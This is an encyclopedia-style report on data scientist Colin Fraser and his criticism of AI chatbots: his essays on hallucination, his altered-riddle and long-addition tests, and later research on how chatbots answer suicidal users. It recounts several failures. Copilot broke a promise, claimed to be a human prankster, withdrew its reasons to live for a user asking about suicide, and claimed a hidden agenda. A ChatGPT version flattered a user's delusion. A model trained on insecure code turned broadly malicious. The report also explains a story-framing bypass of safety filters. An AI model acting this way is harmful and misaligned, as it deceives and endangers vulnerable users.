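# Colin Fraser: data scientist and public critic of claims about AI chatbots

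## Fraser's career and the 2020 essay on Target's pregnancy predictions

Colin Fraser is a Vancouver-based data scientist who writes critically about AI chatbots, in essays on the blogging site Medium and in posts on X, formerly Twitter. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. A chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, that uses a language model to converse with users. Fraser explains in his essays how these programs produce their answers, and he often posts conversations in which chatbots give wrong answers.

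News outlets covered Fraser's work in early 2024, after Fraser posted a conversation in which Copilot gave mixed messages about suicide. Teachers and other writers on AI also used the work. Benjamin Riley, who writes a newsletter and runs workshops on AI and education, used Fraser's test questions in the workshops and considered the Medium essays among the most helpful explanations of generative AI he had found.

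Very little is on record about Fraser's working life. On 28 February 2024, the Bloomberg reporters Davalos and Bass (2024) called him "a Vancouver-based data scientist" in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, but named no employer. Gizmodo's follow-up on the same Copilot conversation, *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm*, describes him as a data scientist at Meta. Benjamin Riley's interview with Fraser (May 2025) gives the same job and employer, and is probably the better evidence because Riley had just spoken with him at length.

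Riley also described exposing chatbots' weaknesses as Fraser's "side hustle". That fits everything else known about the work, which Fraser publishes under his own name and not as Meta research. None of these accounts describes his duties or seniority, and nothing on record indicates that he works on Meta's own language models or has an inside view of them. The most recent description of his job dates from May 2025, so it is unclear where he works in late 2026.

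BrainStation's *Q&A With A Data Science Expert* (2017) profiles a Colin Fraser who was then a data scientist at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and taught a data science course. He may be the subject of this report, but the profile predates the chatbot writing by years and contains nothing that connects him to Meta, so its details about an earlier career in trading and sales don't belong in this biography.

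A 2020 Medium essay disputes the well-known story that an algorithm at the retailer Target detected a teenager's pregnancy before her father knew of it. *Incident 170* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the essay alongside the 2012 articles in *Forbes* and *The New York Times* on Target's predictions, but names no author for it. Fraser's authorship is therefore unconfirmed, and the essay's arguments can't count as evidence of what Fraser thinks.

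Fraser's own recollection is the main source for how the criticism began. Fraser told Riley that the earliest examples were familiar riddles, altered so that the well-known answer was no longer correct, and recalled trying one on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, but gave no date. According to Fraser, the later essay that people talk about most argues that ChatGPT is a fictional character, while an essay on hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact), published about a year before the interview, drew less attention.

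Fraser said that people who see the examples often assume at first that the screenshots are fake. He said they were real and that anyone could check for themselves. Because the public could also use the products Fraser was testing, readers can find out whether a chatbot makes a particular kind of mistake without trusting Fraser's credentials or Meta's. Riley had also seen someone on Twitter try to shame Fraser for undermining trust in AI. Fraser answered that there is no shortage of positive coverage.

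By May 2025 Fraser was also commenting on chatbots' effect on education, and called cheating "the most intractable real-world problem" the technology had presented. He was responding to a *New York Magazine* story about college students who use ChatGPT to write their essays. Fraser thought there was exaggeration in both directions. The story opened with a profile of a man building an AI cheating app, who has an obvious interest in telling reporters that everybody cheats. When Riley cited OpenAI's figure that a third of college students use ChatGPT, Fraser agreed that this was a lot, but pointed out that the figure doesn't separate students who paste in an essay from students who ask about something that confuses them. Even students in the second group benefit only if the answers are right.

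Fraser worried mainly that a teacher may strongly suspect a chatbot wrote a student's essay but be unable to prove it. For this reason, he thought the crisis burdened teachers most. It is hard to dispute that suspicion isn't proof, but he offered no data on detection in the interview, and his remarks there don't fully support the claim that copied text is "undetectable".

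## Fraser's essays on how chatbots produce text

*Hallucinations, Errors, and Dreams* is the only one of Fraser's essays on chatbots with even an approximate date. Riley dates it to around the spring of 2024. The essay that presents ChatGPT as a fictional character is almost certainly *Who are we talking to when we talk to these bots?*, a title that one of Riley's readers mentioned in a comment on the interview. Fraser wrote that essay and *ChatGPT: Automatic expensive BS at scale* no earlier than 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

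### The bird detector

Fraser's main thesis about hallucination is that a language model does something different in use from what it did in training. He contrasts this with older machine-learning systems, such as a program that detects birds. Developers show the program many pictures, each correctly labeled as having a bird or not. Later a user shows it a new picture, and it predicts whether there is a bird in it. The task is the same at both stages, and so is the standard of success, because each picture either contains a bird or doesn't.

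Training a language model starts in much the same way. Developers cut off the end of a text and have the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The correct answer is the token that came next in the original text. When a user types "hello" to the finished model, the program also treats this as a text without its ending, but nobody has removed anything, so there is no correct next token.

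Fraser told Riley that this matters for how people can expect models to behave and how they can expect to control them. The developer of a bird detector can hold back some labelled pictures, count the mistakes on them, and expect a similar rate of mistakes in use if users' pictures resemble the test pictures. A language model's score at restoring missing text can't be used in the same way to predict how often its answers will be false, because the score doesn't count falsehoods. The same process produces true and false sentences, which is probably why the heading over this part of Riley's interview describes language models as "always hallucinating".

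### The next word of what?

Riley tells people who have heard that a chatbot predicts the next word to ask, "The next word of what?" Fraser had a fairly clear answer for a base model, which is a language model trained only to continue text. Such a model predicts the next word according to something like an average of all the text in its training data. He compared it to much simpler n-gram models, which count how often words follow one another and predict the next word from the last one or two.

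*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error the simpler programs make. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it, so it uses only "out of" to continue both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". It can't choose "her mind" in one case and "his mind" in the other, so if both openings are equally common, it will get at least half of the endings wrong. A modern base model avoids this error because, as Fraser said, it predicts from a complicated function of the last several thousand words.

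Base models can produce text that is false, offensive or weird, so companies adapt them before selling them. They write or collect examples of the answers they want, and they ask users which of two responses is better. Fraser described the aim as maximising the probability that whoever reads the output gives it a thumbs up. Riley's question becomes harder to answer after this training on human feedback, because the next word is now a compromise between the patterns in the training text and the model's possibly wrong prediction of what will please the raters. The company's idea of how its product should sound also strongly influences the result.

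The results can be hard to foresee. A few weeks before the interview, OpenAI had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with nearly everything. Fraser had told this version that the actor Ben Affleck was sending him messages through films. It suggested rituals for testing the idea and eventually told him that he and Affleck had a spiritual connection. Fraser said he hadn't read OpenAI's account of what went wrong. He guessed that the model had scored better on whatever the company was testing, and that nobody had tested a prompt about Ben Affleck.

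OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also provide numerical evidence that this stage changes what the model predicts. The model's probabilities matched how often its answers were right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards.

### Whether hallucination can be measured

In the interview, Riley said that benchmarking hallucinations is basically impossible, and credited the point to Fraser. If someone asks a chatbot what two plus two is, "four" is a good first word, but so is "the" if the chatbot goes on to write that the sum is four, so the list of acceptable texts is endless. Fraser agreed, and added that one hopes the model converts the question into a symbolic sum and carries it out, but that it is really complicated to find out whether it does.

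This argument is weaker than the one about the bird detector. Even if no single first token is correct, a whole answer can still be true or false. "Four" and "the sum of two and two is four" are both true, while an answer of five is false whatever word it starts with. Someone grading a chatbot reads the whole answer and, for many questions, can check it against a fact, as with the bird. Fraser relies on this himself whenever he posts a screenshot of a wrong answer. Free text is laborious to grade, and some requests, such as "hello", have no fact to check the reply against, which makes hallucination awkward but far from impossible to measure.

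Training on human feedback also closes part of the gap that Fraser describes between training and use. At this stage the model receives a prompt and writes an answer, instead of being given a text with the end cut off. Apart from the scoring of its answers, it does the same thing in training as in use, as the bird detector does. But the score reflects what a rater liked or what a marking scheme rewarded, and a confident falsehood can do well on either.

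Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, make a similar diagnosis of the later stages of training. They also offer a mathematical account of why base models make errors in the first place. They begin by dividing plausible answers into valid ones and errors, and ask how well a model could sort one kind from the other. To use a language model as a sorter, they count an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. They then consider a mixture of half valid answers and half randomly chosen errors, and work out how many the sorter would get wrong. This gives a lower limit on how often the model will produce errors of its own:

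error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, compares the share of the model's own output that falls above the cut-off with the share of the training text that does. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero.

To see how the formula works, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, giving each date 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The sorter rejects all of them, including the right one, so it gets half of the mixture wrong. Twice one half is 1, and the other terms are tiny or zero, so the model will give a wrong date more than 99% of the time, as one would expect of a blind guess.

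The same reasoning explains why models rarely misspell words but often invent biographical details. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's name doesn't indicate when they were born. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

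Fraser's conclusion about base models therefore holds up well, but Kalai and colleagues explain it differently. They assume that every training text is true and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in training. They concede that the second assumption is unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails. Fraser's argument centers on the mismatch between training and use, but Kalai and colleagues derive hallucinations without that mismatch, so it can't be the whole cause, though it may well make matters worse. They also reject the idea that predicting one word at a time is to blame, since human speakers produce one word at a time too. In their view, the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all.

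*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) gives the mismatch between training and use a smaller role than Fraser does, listing it as one of several causes of hallucination, alongside faults in the data. The discrepancies it describes are also more technical than Fraser's, such as errors in the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text.

Theories of this kind have a weakness that fits Fraser's outlook. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and notes that it counts a statement as true only if it appears in the body of text from which the training data came. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version refers to plausible falsehoods instead, but it links text to truth by assuming that the training data contain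 no errors, when real training data contain many.

None of this makes hallucination unavoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. A model can avoid errors if its developers train it away from simply matching the distribution of text. Chatbots still guess, however. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

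They attribute this to the usual tests, which reward guessing. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers and set a matching penalty for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure gains nothing on average by answering.

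This proposal also helps with the problem of endless wordings, because an examiner can vary the threshold and see whether the model's accuracy and errors change as they should, without listing every acceptable sentence. But it is a proposal about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues don't report training a model this way and measuring the improvement. Fraser accepted that in the ideal case more feedback would teach a model to produce correct information. He thought the results were much less predictable in practice, and the flattering version of ChatGPT gives his view some support.

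### ChatGPT as a fictional character

Fraser didn't go through the argument of this essay, his most discussed, in the interview with Riley, but others have made the same claim. Perhaps the simplest version is by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in an *Atlantic* article that Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* summarises. If someone tells a language model that what follows is a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, it will write the dialogue, and nobody supposes that two conscious men have appeared. Chiang argues that if the characters are instead a helpful AI chatbot and a user, and a real person types the user's lines, the chatbot is still exactly as fictional as Caesar was.

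This is close to a literal description of how developers build chatbots. Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that the software lays out a conversation as a script, with turns for a human and an "Assistant", and the language model completes the Assistant's turn. In an early version, researchers gave a base model fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful, and the model kept writing the Assistant that way. Later training refines the character.

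Ben Schmidt (2023) made the argument in *You've never talked to a language model*, published on his website on 19 February 2023, soon after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose. Schmidt compares the model to a chess engine, which can easily switch sides in the middle of a game. A language model could likewise continue either side of a conversation, but the software lets it write only the chatbot's lines. On this view, the chatbot is a character that the model writes. Schmidt thinks this explains odd behaviour such as Sydney's repeated returns to the subject of its love, because a character who confesses a secret love and then happily drops it would make a poor story.

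Schmidt doesn't mention Fraser, and without a date for Fraser's essay, it is unclear which came first. Neither was the first to have the idea. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, don't claim it as their own and credit writers going back to 2022. These writers include the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. Riley noticed that Fraser's description of next-word prediction matches Shanahan's almost word for word.

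There is fairly good recent evidence that the comparison with fiction predicts how chatbots behave, which would make it more than a figure of speech. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. The model then produced text expressing a desire to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This makes sense if training changes which character the model is writing, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. It is hard to explain if training only adds a habit. The broader malice didn't appear when researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, which fits the character explanation because a character who writes bad code on request is just following instructions.

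The idea also explains some hallucinations better than the bird detector does. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending business, promised to deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and red tie. The promise is absurd coming from a computer program but natural for a human shopkeeper.

A character can even move from one model to another. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) asked 12 models for fables about animals and collected about 4,500 texts. They gave the models no special instructions, the original Bing instructions, or only the words "You are Sydney". Sydney's conversations had spread online and into the training data of later models, so those three words were enough for newer models to imitate her. In at least one case, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reproduced Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases. However,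 the researchers didn't fully compare the styles, and the original Sydney is no longer available.

But ChatGPT is an unusual character. A base model can take on almost any voice, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes how later training replaces that flexibility with one consistent voice. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the Assistant as a privileged persona rather than one fleeting role among many. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reaches a similar view from work on self-recognition. It finds that some models with this later training can pick out their own writing by recognising the Assistant's style, while base models can't. A model can still drift out of this character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, as it talks with a simulated user in emotional distress,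 and finds that the activity moves away from the Assistant as the conversation goes on.

There are philosophical objections too. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) rejects the view that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, in which they treat the chatbot as a character able to make assertions. One reason is that if scientific theories are fictions in the same sense, little contrast remains between literal and fictional speakers. A more practical difficulty is that many users don't know they are playing. As *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) observes, people engage with chatbots much as they do with characters in novels, but readers of novels generally remain aware that they are reading fiction. A fictional speaker can still be right or wrong about the real world, so calling ChatGPT a character doesn't settle whether its answers are reliable.

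People also draw different lessons from the claim. The reader who commented on Riley's interview was using Fraser's essay in a workshop to dispel the illusion that chatbots are intelligent conversation partners. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant in human terms, because asking what a person like the Assistant would do is a good way to predict its behaviour. These positions are compatible. Schmidt had already accepted that we can say a chatbot wants things, just as we can say Mr Darcy proposed marriage.

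Marks and colleagues leave open the possibility that the underlying model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them, which would matter a great deal for safety. Fraser didn't discuss this possibility in the interview, or say whether he thinks AI systems are dangerous or capable of scheming. Calling ChatGPT a fictional character doesn't commit him to a view on whether the underlying model has its own goals.

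## The February 2024 conversation with Microsoft's Copilot

In late February 2024, Fraser posted on X a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot, formerly Bing Chat. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Gizmodo, whose reporter reviewed the whole conversation, published the fullest account.

Fraser began by asking Copilot not to use emojis, because they gave him panic attacks. Copilot promised not to, then used emojis in all six of its replies. In one, it claimed to be a human prankster who knew about the phobia and found it funny.

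Fraser also asked whether he should "just end it all". Copilot first told him not to and gave reasons to live. It then took those reasons back one by one and added that he had no way to tell whether it was being honest. Later replies implied that Copilot often lied and had a hidden agenda, and listed ways it could oppose him, including hacking his devices, though nothing in the coverage indicates that it could really do this.

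Gizmodo wrote in its headline that Copilot suggested self-harm. Davalos and Bass, reporting for Bloomberg, wrote of "mixed messages", which better describes the passage that both outlets quote. The reply contains no instructions, but it would still be terrible for someone in danger to read.

### Microsoft's explanation and Fraser's

Microsoft looked into the disturbing replies that people had posted on social media and said that users had caused them by deliberately trying to fool Copilot. Bloomberg called this prompt injection, which means writing text that makes a chatbot ignore its instructions. Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote a book on attacks against machine-learning systems, told Bloomberg that a chatbot which refuses to explain how to build a bomb may reveal the recipe if the user asks for a scene in a story instead.

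Microsoft said in a statement that the behaviour was limited to a few prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and that people using Copilot as intended wouldn't see it. The company said it had strengthened its filters to detect and block such prompts. Gizmodo presents the statement as an accusation against Fraser personally, but the text it quotes is identical to what Bloomberg printed and doesn't mention him. Microsoft didn't explain in the statement which of Fraser's messages had bypassed a safety system, or how.

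Fraser denied using subterfuge, telling Bloomberg that there was nothing "particularly sneaky or tricky" about what he had done. On X he called it "incredibly reckless and irresponsible" of Microsoft to make Copilot available to everyone in the world.

The full conversation gives some support to both accounts. One of Fraser's messages contained more than two dozen questions on a range of topics, and Gizmodo thought he was trying to confuse the chatbot. Another implied that Copilot had already said it considered itself the Joker, the Batman villain, although Fraser had never asked about the character. If a chatbot is in effect writing a character's lines, as Fraser argues elsewhere, then a message like this prompts it to write a villain's. Fraser is therefore partly responsible for Gizmodo's headline, which also has Copilot calling itself the Joker, and "nothing tricky" is too generous a description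 of the whole conversation.

But Microsoft's explanation doesn't fit the rest of the conversation well. Copilot broke its promise about emojis in its first reply, and Gizmodo judged it unhinged from the start. Neither the request to leave out emojis nor the question about ending it all tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions, and a person in real trouble might type something close to that question.

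Fraser was probably testing the system. His opening request closely resembles one then circulating on Reddit because it provoked strange replies, and he may have known this, though neither outlet says so. But someone can test a chatbot without tricking it, by asking a plain question and publishing the answer.

Fraser's motives have little bearing on whether a public product should answer this way. Copilot had only the text of his messages, and someone in despair could have written the same words. People in a crisis may also write confusedly or ask too many questions at once. Microsoft could fairly reply that no filter will stop every determined attacker, and that text which appears only after an elaborate attack puts few ordinary users at risk. That defence is reasonable when a chatbot gives a prohibited recipe inside a story, but much weaker when the user has asked a direct question about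 suicide.

### How reports merged two cases

Bloomberg's article also describes a Reddit user, not Fraser, who told Copilot that they had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and that emojis would cause them "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, used three more, and then said it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Both conversations involved emojis and a cruel reply, and some later reports combined them. The headline of TweakTown's *Microsoft responds its AI telling a user with PTSD* attributes the subject of suicide, which came from Fraser's conversation, to the Reddit user's. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Tells User 'Maybe You Don't Have Anything to Live'* distinguishes the two people but adds that Fraser "expressed feelings of hopelessness", which neither Gizmodo nor Bloomberg reports.

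The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is no more reliable here. Software writes its summaries, and two of them disagree about the cause. *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* states as fact that prompt injection was the cause, then adds that at least one user reported harmful replies without it. *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* reports manipulation only as Microsoft's claim, but combines the PTSD and Joker conversations into the experience of one "vulnerable user". Neither entry adds evidence about the cause, since both summarise news coverage. A third, *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), concerns a different prompt, which gave Copilot a godlike persona that demanded obedience.

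### How often Copilot did this

Fraser's transcript shows that Copilot could produce such a reply, but not how often it did, because readers don't know how many conversations went normally and someone looking for failures will naturally post those.

Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’* comes closest to a measurement. Its reporter, Jacob Roach, tried versions of the Reddit prompt at least 20 times. He had assumed the posted screenshots were fake until the prompt worked for him too. He used Copilot's Creative mode, which is informal and full of emojis. Sometimes Copilot answered without an emoji, closed the conversation and asked him to start a new topic. Whenever the first paragraph contained an emoji, the reply got steadily worse. Copilot handled similar requests about punctuation, such as avoiding commas, surprisingly well, and it was more apologetic when Roach mentioned only "great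 distress". It pointed him to help for PTSD in only one conversation.

Roach's trials are evidence that the replies were not a fluke, but he doesn't say how many were bad, and he used the Reddit prompt, not Fraser's. He also partly sided with Microsoft, writing that he was trying to break Copilot and that a normal user shouldn't run into this.

Even 20 attempts are often too few to detect a rare failure. If one conversation in a hundred goes badly wrong, someone who tries 20 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no failure. At that rate, a company that handles a million such conversations would have about 10,000 bad ones. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For a service with 100 million weekly users, that would be about 150,000 people.

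Researchers have to ask a chatbot the same question many times to measure how often it responds in a particular way. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, asking each question 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the interface that software developers use. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the chatbots gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time through the apps and 24.8% of the time through the developer interfaces.

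The gap shows how much can depend on the product a company builds around a model. This matters for Fraser's case because he used Microsoft's public product, so his result reflects whatever safeguards Microsoft had in place. Roach likewise thought the hostile personality was specific to Microsoft's chatbot and not shared by ChatGPT, even though both used OpenAI's models. Cantor and colleagues didn't include Copilot among the five chatbots they tested, so their figures can't be used to judge whether Microsoft's stronger filters worked.

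### Chatbots and users at risk in 2025 and 2026

The leading chatbots are now much less likely to answer as Copilot did. OpenAI revised ChatGPT in October 2025 with advice from more than 170 experts, and The Decoder reports that the share of suicide-related replies meeting the company's standard rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also reports that experts found 39% fewer undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations.

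These results come from a company testing its own product, but independent tests also show progress. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes an evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. Most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been obvious. A single reply might urge the user to seek support and also supply the note. Copilot's answer to Fraser was also mixed, but its harmful part was openly hostile and therefore easier to spot.

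Chatbots now almost always recommend seeking help in their first reply to a user who openly mentions suicidal thoughts. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. In 99.7% of them, the first reply recommended a crisis line or some other outside help. The scripted user then turned the help down, up to ten times, for as long as the chatbot kept suggesting it. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept suggesting help through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01.

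This shouldn't be read as a ranking. During the refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in only 2%. Nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat advice that a person has rejected. Suicide-prevention training suggests asking what is keeping the person from getting help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help did that. Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot in five cases, and the newer version gave up sooner in all five, so a new release isn't necessarily an improvement.

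Chatbots do worse when distress emerges gradually. An OpenAI spokesperson said in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise "warning signs that emerge over time". Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this ability in six models in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*. They worked with three mental health support workers on scenarios where a user asks for help with everyday tasks while dropping five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse.

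When all five hints came in one message, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three models from other companies met the support workers' standards in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the same hints were spread over 21 messages, the four models met them in 3% to 6%. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 87%. The hints were about distress in general, so the results don't measure how often the models fail suicidal users. But they are evidence against the idea that chatbots fail only people who try to bypass the safety systems, because the simulated users were just asking for help with things like dinner and a message to a friend.

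*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on chat logs from people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots often discouraged self-harm but in many instances responded badly to a person in crisis. Every participant had talked to a chatbot that misrepresented its sentience or abilities, much as Copilot did when it claimed to be a human prankster. Because the researchers recruited people who reported harm, the logs can't show how common any of this is among all users.

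The most common failure now seems to be giving too little help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians. The median model met 94.5% of the clinicians' criteria for avoiding harmful content, weighted by importance, but only 46% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where models fully recognised the crisis, they missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified, though in most of these they still offered some way to reach a person.

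Microsoft said its stronger filters would block prompts, but blocking a prompt doesn't solve this problem and may add to it. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models and found that risky replies to suicidal users came mainly from inattention to what the user had disclosed, but also from refusing to engage. Given a response protocol developed by clinicians, the models produced less risky replies and refused less often.

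## Fraser's tests with altered riddles, long sums and research tasks

Most of Fraser's tests are less alarming than the Copilot conversation. He asks a chatbot a question with a clear right answer and posts its wrong answer. In his May 2025 interview with Riley, he went through the main examples, though he gave few dates and often didn't name the model.

### Altered riddles

One of Fraser's first tests used the Monty Hall problem. Fallis and Lewis trace the puzzle to the statistician Steve Selvin, who posed it in a journal in 1975. It became famous through Marilyn vos Savant's magazine column in 1990. In the puzzle, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, which hide one car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door.

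Switching wins two times in three, though many people think the odds are even. The first pick is right one time in three, and then switching loses. Otherwise the contestant has picked a goat, the host has to reveal the other goat, and the remaining door hides the car. Mind Matters (2025) explains more briefly that the contestant already knew at least one of the other doors hid a goat, so seeing it doesn't change the one-third chance that the first pick was right. Switching has this advantage only because the host knows where the car is. If he opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, the odds would be even.

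Fraser gave GPT-3 a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were transparent. A contestant who can see the car will pick it, so switching means giving it up for a goat. GPT-3's answer was almost always to switch. When Fraser objected that the doors were transparent, the response was that this was a common misconception. He had expected this because the internet is full of explanations of why one should always switch, and he thought the model would repeat the average of that text.

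By May 2025 newer models rarely made this mistake. Fraser was "quite sure" that OpenAI had trained them on examples like his. The improvement alone doesn't establish that, since a generally better model would also get the answer right. But he had another altered riddle that the models still got wrong, which makes his suspicion more plausible.

In the original riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Altered versions make clear that the surgeon is the father, so there is nothing to solve. Fraser said that for some reason the companies couldn't "iron that one out". Later that month Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, tried a version on Claude Sonnet 4 with an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". The model replied that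 the riddle played on assumptions about gender roles and began listing explanations. The AI Incident Database describes researchers who stated outright that the father was the surgeon and found that some models still answered "mother".

Inspired by Fraser's examples, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested the weakness on a larger scale in *PHANTOM RECALL*. They took 25 classic puzzles that the best models solve almost perfectly and wrote 149 altered versions with different answers. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), got 59.7% of the altered versions right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58.4%, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o got 29.5%.

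Some of these puzzles are poor evidence, though. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting "a single fur wet", and the model has to say whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This question does contain a trick, so it is correct to look for one.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran a cleaner test by removing the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days later. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people recruited at Princeton University showed the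 opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. In about nine out of ten of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models supplied a trick where none was needed.

To check whether memorisation caused the errors, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence for Fraser's explanation of the Monty Hall result.

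But the averages combine models that performed very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right across genuine and altered riddles combined. The researchers collected every answer with reasoning modes switched off, so the results are strong evidence that models tend to fall back on the familiar answer when they respond immediately, but much weaker evidence about chatbots that work through a question first.

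### Long sums and decimals

Fraser had also tested addition, "pretty extensively" by his own account. He said that even the best models started to fail at around 40 digits. He concluded that a model that gets such a sum wrong "wasn't adding", because a child who knows how to add can do a 40-digit sum, however slowly.

A wrong answer to a long sum doesn't show that a model wasn't adding, just as a child who forgets to carry a one in the twenty-third column has still been adding. The kinds of mistakes a model makes can show whether it is following the right method carelessly or guessing, so Bie, Dick and colleagues, all at Google, studied those mistakes in *AI-rithmetic* (2026). They gave several models 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most were already making a noticeable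 number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Most of the errors were of two kinds that a schoolteacher would recognise. A model either lined the two numbers up wrongly, as if it had shifted one of them sideways, or got a borderline carry wrong. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so a model that fails to carry will start its answer with a 2 instead of a 3. In 10 + 19, they add up to 9, so a model that carries by mistake will start with a 3 instead of a 2. These two kinds of error accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

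Bie and colleagues found that models often get borderline carries wrong, and that these errors are more or less independent. If the chance of error on each is p, a sum with n borderline carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n. About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 40-digit sum has around eight. A model that gets 95% of these carries right will get all eight right about 66% of the time, and all 20 or so in a 100-digit sum about 36% of the time. It would be odd to say that such a model isn't adding at all.

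Fraser is right, however, that models don't add as a child does. A child works from right to left and knows each carry before writing the next digit. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for each carry before writing the digits to its right. Unlike a child, GPT-5 also did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits numbers into three-digit tokens. Bie and colleagues conclude that models use error-prone strategies instead of a reliable method of addition, which is close to Fraser's view and easier to defend.

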